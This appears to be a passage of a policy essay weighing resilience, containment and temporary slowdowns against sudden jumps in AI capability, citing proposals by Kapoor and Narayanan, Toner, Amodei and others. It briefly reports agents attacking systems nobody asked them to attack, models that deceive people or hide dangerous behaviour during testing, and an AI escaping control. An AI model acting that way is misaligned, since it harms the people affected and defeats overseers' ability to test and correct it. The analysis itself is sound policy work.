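Some of these measures are much easier to reverse than others. A government can merge two regulators, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. A government that wants to keep the option to change course could start by giving defenders access to models through a developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw that access later. It would have to be more careful about open releases of the most capable models.

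Few people object to the first three groups, but the US government has done little about them. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to share information, and schools, hospitals and power companies have to improve their own security. A president can restrict a few AI companies with much less help. Restrictions are also morally satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that created the risk.

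The case for resilience has a practical weakness, because a policy that needs good government at every level may fail in a country that doesn't have it. A sudden crisis would also make quick restrictions even more tempting. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments have to improve at ordinary policymaking anyway, because AI won't be the last dangerous technology. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

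### What a jump would change

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff. They expect AI to gradually take over more of AI research, without a single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that rewrote its own code overnight would still have to wait for clinical trial results.

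The slow adoption of new technology is a better argument against sudden economic change than against sudden attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Defenders often have to wait for that process. A hospital, for example, may need a budget, a contract and staff training before it can use an AI tool to repair its software. Slow adoption could therefore give attackers an advantage just after a jump in AI capability.

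In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor set out some of the conditions that would prove them wrong. They wrote the joint statement with three members of the AI Futures Project who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. It defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI wouldn't be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. In that case, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

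They also acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI developers achieve recursive self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale".

These concessions matter for policy only if someone notices in time that the conditions have been met. According to the same guide, a new breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make readers more sceptical of the normal view. That is sensible advice about a single product launch, but a government also needs to know how much evidence would be enough to justify more scepticism. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their system for testing AI agents into an early warning system that would show when agents reach the abilities needed for large effects on the world.

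The case for some measures doesn't depend on who is right about the speed of AI progress. Both sides of the joint statement want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve rapidly inside a company without outsiders knowing. They agree that this could be catastrophic, and they want information about capabilities, safety incidents and test results to reach the public quickly. They also agree that current AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

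By November 2026 recursive self-improvement had become much more important to Kapoor and Narayanan's work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation whose first question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still doubt most forecasts of explosive progress, and their tests of AI agents on open-ended research are meant to check those doubts and give early warning.

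The missing quadrant is one corner of a chart that sorts people by whether they take two things seriously: AI's power to transform society, and the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics share this expectation, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people take only the obstacles seriously, and often want to protect existing professions and institutions from change.

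Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They think institutions need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't want preserving the status quo to become a goal in itself.

This version of the argument depends less on AI progress being slow. If powerful models are going to improve quickly and spread widely, defences become more urgent. The argument still depends on people being able to limit what the models do in the world.

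### Resilience as national strategy

Like Kapoor and Narayanan, RAND (2026) wants resilience at the centre of policy. It proposes this in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, on the grounds that experts disagree sharply about how fast AI will advance and what it will do. The strategy covers the economy, communities and national security. RAND distinguishes resilience from the wait-and-see approach that governments have taken to AI and the do-nothing approach they took to social media. In its view, neither approach has made society better able to withstand pressure from technology.

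Resilience might matter more after a jump. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily between systems. Resilience may mostly protect profits if AI goes fairly well, but a country's survival could depend on its ability to recover if incidents spread through infrastructure and supply chains.

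Jackson also thinks a modest advantage in resilience could become decisive over time. For example, if two economies start at the same size but AI accidents reduce growth in one from 3% a year to 2.5%, that economy will be about 14% smaller than the other after 30 years.

Resilience could also make countries less desperate to develop AI first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike reduced the pressure to attack first. It proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, which would help deter conflict and protect technological progress without an all-out race. This conflicts with mutual assured AI malfunction, which relies on AI projects being easy to sabotage.

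But the AI industry's resilience is different from society's. If a developer spreads its computing power and backup copies across many protected sites, a foreign attacker will find it harder to destroy the project, but the developer's own government may also find it harder to shut down a system that has escaped control. People who fear an AI takeover therefore have reason to be wary of this kind of resilience, even if they welcome better hospitals and power grids.

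### When prevention is the only plan

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Isaak Mengesha, 2026) examines AI companies' own plans for managing severe risks. The plans cover tests of a model's capabilities, conditions for releasing it and limits on its use. They contain much less about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together if prevention failed. For example, a company may know when it would withhold a model but have no agreed plan for one that copies itself to outside computers.

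Mengesha argues that prevention is unlikely to be perfect. Even if it works about 99% of the time, the chance of at least one failure across 50 dangerous situations is about 39%. Governments and companies that can't respond to failures have to rely more and more on prevention, even though they know it will sometimes fail. This can make containment look like the only possible strategy.

Companies have little reason to fix this themselves. A company that keeps an emergency team on standby pays the full cost, while its competitors and the public share the benefits. Companies may also avoid firm commitments because they want to keep their options open.

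Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan. The plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would use. The authority would then look for gaps, such as a developer expecting its cloud provider to shut down a dangerous system immediately while the provider plans to wait for a court order. An organisation that ignored its own trigger could forfeit a bond.

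A registry would let organisations find some of their mistakes before a crisis, while they had time to correct them. They couldn't use it to predict which surprise was coming, and a sharp jump could produce a situation that no scenario covers.

### Errors that nobody survives

MIRI objects to trial and error because nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. Wildavsky recognised this limit in *Trial Without Error*, where he wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overload a society's ability to respond, so societies should guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky's theory therefore doesn't recommend trial and error with a system that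 has a substantial chance of causing extinction.

He would still have asked which dangers belong on the list. People can imagine endless disasters, and guarding against all of them would use up the resources needed for the one that happens. Bostrom and MIRI would put AI takeover near the top. Narayanan and Kapoor are much less sure it belongs there, because they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

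Even without a risk of extinction, a sharp jump would make learning from experience harder. Mengesha notes that other fields, such as nuclear safety, learned to coordinate over decades, partly in response to accidents. AI incidents could be too severe, and the time to respond too short, for people to learn that way. He accepts that prevention is still the best investment against existential risk, but argues that additional effort would do the most good in resilience.

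Besides their disputed argument that developers will get enough practice on less important decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences outside the model. Strong cybersecurity protects a power grid from a misaligned AI as well as from a criminal, and operators can give each system only the permissions it needs. They also expect AI to help people detect deception, since developers can examine a model's internals.

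These defences don't require anyone to solve alignment first, and they would be useful even if every attempt at nonproliferation failed. The case for them is convincing if an AI system is better than people at some tasks but still depends on permissions and equipment that people control. It is less convincing if the system can find flaws in every defence at once or persuade people to give it more access.

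In their joint statement in Asterisk, both sides want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to develop controls that work even if it is. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls can also help manage more advanced AI. *AI 2027* expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If they do, years of practice with weaker systems might not prepare anyone for the first strong one.

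## The case for slowing and restricting AI to buy time

One compromise between containment and resilience is to restrict or slow AI for a limited time and use that time to prepare. This approach doesn't depend on containment lasting for ever, but its supporters disagree about what most needs preparing. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, wants time for society to build defences against misuse, while Amodei wants it mainly to make AI systems themselves safer.

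### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that advanced AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. But she rejects their conclusion that governments should try to keep such models away from dangerous actors indefinitely.

Toner's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any given time, while a fixed-capability target covers any system with a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government can monitor the frontier by concentrating on a few enormous computing clusters. But once a system has achieved a particular ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class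 cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

The risk of misuse depends on a fixed level of capability, because a terrorist can use any model that is good enough. Suppose reproducing a dangerous ability costs $100 million, and the cost falls by 90% every year. It would cost $1 million after two years and $1,000 after five. Inspectors could start by watching a handful of companies, but they would eventually have to watch almost anyone with a computer.

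Toner uses uranium to make the same point. If the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating people with large gardens, since soil naturally contains a little uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. She therefore thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips.

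Her alternative is to prepare during the time between the most advanced models gaining an ability and widely available models gaining it. She calls this period an adaptation buffer. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Power companies could improve their security, and software makers could build the newest AI capabilities into defensive products before attackers get them. Health authorities could stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines faster. Many of these measures don't involve AI.

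Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer by delaying its end, for instance when companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents appear months or years later. Better forecasting can also lengthen it by starting it earlier. Some companies run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons, and a worrying result gives defenders a reason to start work. When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

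She also describes two limits to her argument. First, the buffer may be too short. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would be pessimistic about humanity's chances. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models that are already widely downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave defenders almost no buffer. Second, her argument doesn't cover an AI takeover. People have long adapted to criminals getting stronger tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

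A sharp jump could bring either problem. Toner's strategy works best when people can foresee a particular misuse, so dealing with a sudden advance at the frontier requires something else as well.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing frontier AI development. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

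His other reason was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because developers wouldn't have known what to do with the extra time. Studying the risks of powerful AI on the models available then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Newer models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so safety researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

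His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its competitors.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.
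3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The heads of competing companies soon supported Amodei too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

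Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that by late November the White House had recommended similar steps to the industry and moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

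Part 2 appeared on 30 November. In it Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both recursive self-improvement and the pace of the frontier. He also describes three measures that Anthropic had adopted on its own:

| Measure | What it holds back | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Training delay** of at least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining, the initial training stage, of the next model | Other research and development |
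| **Pause in general release** until filters against misuse improve | Public access to new frontier models | Research and development inside the company |
| **14-day wait** after training each model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in research to make future models more capable | Safety research with the new model, and all research with older ones |

Amodei says he will extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic wants the time mainly to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. It has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and plans to move over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

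Only the pause in general release directly lengthens Toner's adaptation buffer. It keeps a new capability away from attackers while Anthropic can still share it with chosen defenders. But it does little to slow capability growth inside the company, so it isn't really pacing. The other two measures are meant to affect the frontier, and neither helps much against a capability that has already spread.

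### How much time the measures buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that a six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous AI by only two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress and assumes that pretraining stops while research and development continue. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use all the improvements once training starts, which would let the company recover most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

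The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that using it throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the wait to every small improvement.

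Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They find that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait postpones it by 37. They use the same AI Futures Project model, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Making researchers wait to use each new model slows them modestly, because they can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, researchers do work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so each wait sets them back ten days. Over twelve models, the delays would total 120 days.

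None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. A delay of two or three days would not help a hospital that needs a year to replace its old equipment.

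But the estimate leaves out some benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it could prevent a dangerous capability from spreading early, which would be valuable even if the next model arrived on almost the same date.

### Who wants a longer slowdown

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown because it doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland recommends stopping AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The group's Plan A includes a pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *View* describes the plan as a little like a fairy tale because it depends on world leaders setting aside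 politics and greed.

Amodei won't stop alone, and in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley explains why this can be rational. Suppose Anthropic believes there is an 80% chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. By its own estimates, stopping alone would make a bad outcome more likely. The argument holds only if the company judges itself accurately, and every competitor can reason the same way.

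A common objection to any American slowdown is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than it seems, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. They can train on an American model's answers or copy methods that American companies have already tested. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is about six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

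If American companies held new models back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power used for research would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. These estimates rest on limited evidence about how much Chinese companies copy. If they are roughly right, the United States could slow down on its own for some months without losing its lead, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

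### Whether the companies can be trusted with the brakes

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, as a business risk. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. A false statement to investors would be legally risky, so Anthropic probably did move the date, but moving it doesn't show how much the company gave up.

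Embedded evaluators could help with this, but Zvi complains that companies are giving them less access than employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that required tests and risk reports would achieve much without enforcement. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because the government backs those supervisors with the threat of serious penalties. He thinks the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and points out that Amodei didn't delay Anthropic's stock market listing despite his worries.

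Other critics worry that restrictions would help the companies that propose them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the view of Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that the largest AI companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators honest. The economics blog Noahpinion argues instead that a slowdown at the frontier would let smaller competitors catch up, so the companies' support for one shows that their fear is sincere.

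Which of them is right depends on the rule. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would mostly burden the leading developers, while an expensive licence that every developer needs would protect them. The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement doesn't settle the question, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

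Temporary restrictions can also become permanent. Under Amodei's proposal, a government agency could substantially increase the 60-to-90-day wait. Officials might find it easier to lengthen a wait than to shorten it, because the public would blame them for a disaster but would rarely notice a benefit that arrived late. This is especially worrying for restrictions on a fixed capability because, by Toner's argument about falling costs, a government that renewed them every year would have to control more people each time.

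In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress think tank, try to reduce these dangers. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They want the government to prepare now but to slow companies down only after automated AI research passes a threshold at which it is likely to be seriously dangerous. They also want to avoid any regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies.

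### What people do with the time

A slowdown helps only if people use it to do the work it was meant to allow. Anthropic has at least assigned people to security and alignment. But a local water company gains nothing from the delay unless someone pays for its repairs during it, and Kapoor and Narayanan have complained that the US government does little about resilience.

As a partial answer, Fist and colleagues propose that once AI research passes their threshold, the government give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. Spreading existing AI could build resilience while the riskiest research slows, for example if a company used the freed computing power to find flaws in hospital software. They also recommend speeding up technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption.

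Governments can redirect money and staff more easily than they can create knowledge. They can buy masks as soon as they have the money, but they can't be sure of solving alignment in a year. Extra time is therefore more predictably useful against known forms of misuse than against AI takeover, although fear of takeover is a large part of the reason for slowing AI.

### When pacing stores up a jump

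Slowing AI development can itself cause a sudden jump in capability if progress continues unseen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond set limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but warn that it would create an overhang, a store of unused progress.

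Suppose capability normally rises by ten points a month, and a limit on training holds it steady for six months while research on better methods continues at full speed. When the limit ends, a company could use all six months of discoveries in one training run and gain close to 60 points within weeks. Defenders would have had more time to prepare, but the advance would come much faster than without the limit. Someone could also steal the unused methods and give them to a developer who never accepted the limit.

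Other forms of pacing also create overhangs. If companies move computing power from capabilities research to safety, they can move it back. If they have to wait before using a new model for research, the finished model can speed up their work as soon as the wait ends.

Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained first. This depends largely on whether defenders know what to prepare for. If an electricity company needs six months to replace equipment with a known flaw, it is better off with six quiet months followed by a jump than with a gradual rise that starts immediately. But if the danger is a new ability that appears only in the stronger model, the quiet months may help little, and the jump leaves less time to react.

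A wait after training is more informative than a delay before it, because testers have a finished model to study. The LessWrong user annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to enforce such a wait. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and for a fixed number of days could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would last ten days at first and might later rise to 90. The fingerprint would also give outsiders a date they could check. The developer could keep training later versions during the wait, partly because blocking this would let unused methods accumulate. However, models that recognise tests could still hide dangerous behaviour for the whole period.

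A limit has to slow research as well as the use of its results if it is to prevent a jump rather than postpone it. Larsen and colleagues would extend Pachocki's proposal to limit progress in training methods. The AI Futures Project also favours limits on computing power for AI research. Amodei is open to these, but Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei prefers to block training until safeguards are ready, because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

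The effect of a limit also depends on how it ends. If regulators raised it in small steps, people could test each level of capability before the next one arrived. But if it collapsed because one company broke the agreement, competitors would have a strong incentive to use the progress they had accumulated all at once.

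## Whether a sharp jump is likely, and whether outsiders would see it

AI could make a sharp jump because a limit suddenly ends, but a jump could also come in the ordinary course of research. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how often to expect one.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

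The researchers examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. In 20 of them, they found a total of 88 jumps, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In many cases the earlier data were too patchy to show a clear trend, so the jump may not have been real. Only ten events clearly produced a jump of a century or more. Nuclear weapons were one of them. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful.

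About one new data point in 70 was a clear jump of this size. That probably overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain them. It found no jump of even ten years in the two AI trends it checked, which were the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, where the AlexNet system made a famous advance in 2012.

People could have predicted some of the jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the intercontinental missile. A missile that coasts across the Atlantic has to travel far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, so anyone who followed both trends could have seen that the record speed for delivering a weapon across the ocean would jump once rockets had the range.

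AI could cross a threshold in a similar way. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Someone who measured only single steps would see steady improvement while the share of attacks that succeed jumped.

A ten-year threshold is also too coarse for planning defences against AI, because a jump of a few months could use up most of an adaptation buffer. Mythos Preview was a jump of about that size. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's internal capability index, a gain that had previously taken about six months. By AI Impacts' method, that is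 a discontinuity of about four months. Fitting a new trend line gives a higher estimate of more than eight months of progress in two. Both estimates depend on a single model, and a company can get a one-off gain by training a larger model than usual.

### When AI research would feed on itself

Forecasts of a much larger jump usually rely on recursive self-improvement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could work, and calls both speculative. AI agents could improve the algorithms they run on, which would make them better at improving algorithms. Or models could write their own training material, learn from it and then write better material.

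Progress accelerates only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the work needed for the next gain grows. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and every doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. But if each needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows even though AI keeps making researchers faster.

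In general, each doubling takes *d*/*s* times as long as the one before, where *s* is the factor by which research speeds up and *d* is the factor by which the work grows. If *s* stays larger than *d*, the doublings come closer together until another constraint slows them.

Computing power could limit how much AI speeds up research. Researchers need it for experiments, and some experiments take weeks however quickly someone writes the code. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI makes everything else instant, the project is only twice as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It adds that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

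Estimates of how tight this bottleneck is differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double in speed, while Anthropic's estimate implied about 40 times as fast. AI could also loosen the bottleneck by finding methods that need less computing power. A METR employee quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks such savings account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

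Real-world data could be another bottleneck. In the joint Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI able to do everything people do would have to learn from feedback in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. The *AI 2027* side expects progress to remain continuous but speed up dramatically once AI has fully automated AI research.

The need for real-world feedback is a stronger reason to doubt a sharp jump in AI's ability to run a company than in its ability to do mathematics or hack. A manager may wait a year to learn whether a decision was right, while a hacker knows within seconds whether a program has crashed. A jump could therefore come in cyberattacks long before it came in most other work.

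### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on AI development inside their labs, but they measure different things. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic set out to track how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

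There is no standard method for such an index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI has done.

In a November follow-up to its September report, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

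Clymer and colleagues suggest that AI has automated most of a laboratory's research when the laboratory would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep coding agents for three months. That is close to half, but the question was hypothetical and the researchers didn't have to live with the result.

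People still supply most of the ideas. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November figures, OpenAI's safety researchers and those who handle the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's two latest flagship models. Researchers who work on initial training had developed some ideas with an agent, and one of them said the agent had suggested important ones.

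### Whether progress is speeding up

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score has risen in a fairly straight line since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Three measurements give different pictures of what has happened since:

| Who measured | What they measured | Result |
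|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI** | The best released models since September 2024 | 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning |
| **OpenAI** | Leading models since August 2025, on its own version of Epoch's index | 16.4 points a year |
| **METR** | Anthropic's models since October 2025, including unreleased ones | About twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times |

The last result comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

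Doubling the rate of progress is not a discontinuity by itself, but it halves the time defenders have to prepare.

The strongest evidence against an imminent jump comes from tests of open-ended research, whose answers can't be checked automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the CRUX project's first such tests. The team took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credit and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

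The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they dropped good ideas after weak tests on small datasets. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats rather than rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

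Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Developers have also released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from improving measurable scores, AI could speed it up greatly without being able to write a good paper.

The tests also don't rule out quick improvement. The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the experts later found. If these reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, a developer could use their verdicts to train better agents. But both papers were poor, so the AI reviewers may reject every paper.

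Newer models have the same weakness in other work. Epoch AI tested six models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*). The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter research tasks than popular forecasts assume. He also finds that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks a computer can check and open-ended ones.

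The evidence makes jumps of several months quite plausible, since one has probably already happened. AI is speeding up research, at least at Anthropic, but the CRUX results and the source of OpenAI's ideas suggest that people still do part of the work that AI can't yet do. A jump of decades would probably require AI to take over that part too. Nobody has shown that it can, but success on OpenAI's longer research tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the present limits may not last.

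### Surprise without a jump

Forecasters can also be surprised when progress is smooth. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world politics, were among those who underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

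| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath**, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| **Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time**, in human working time | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
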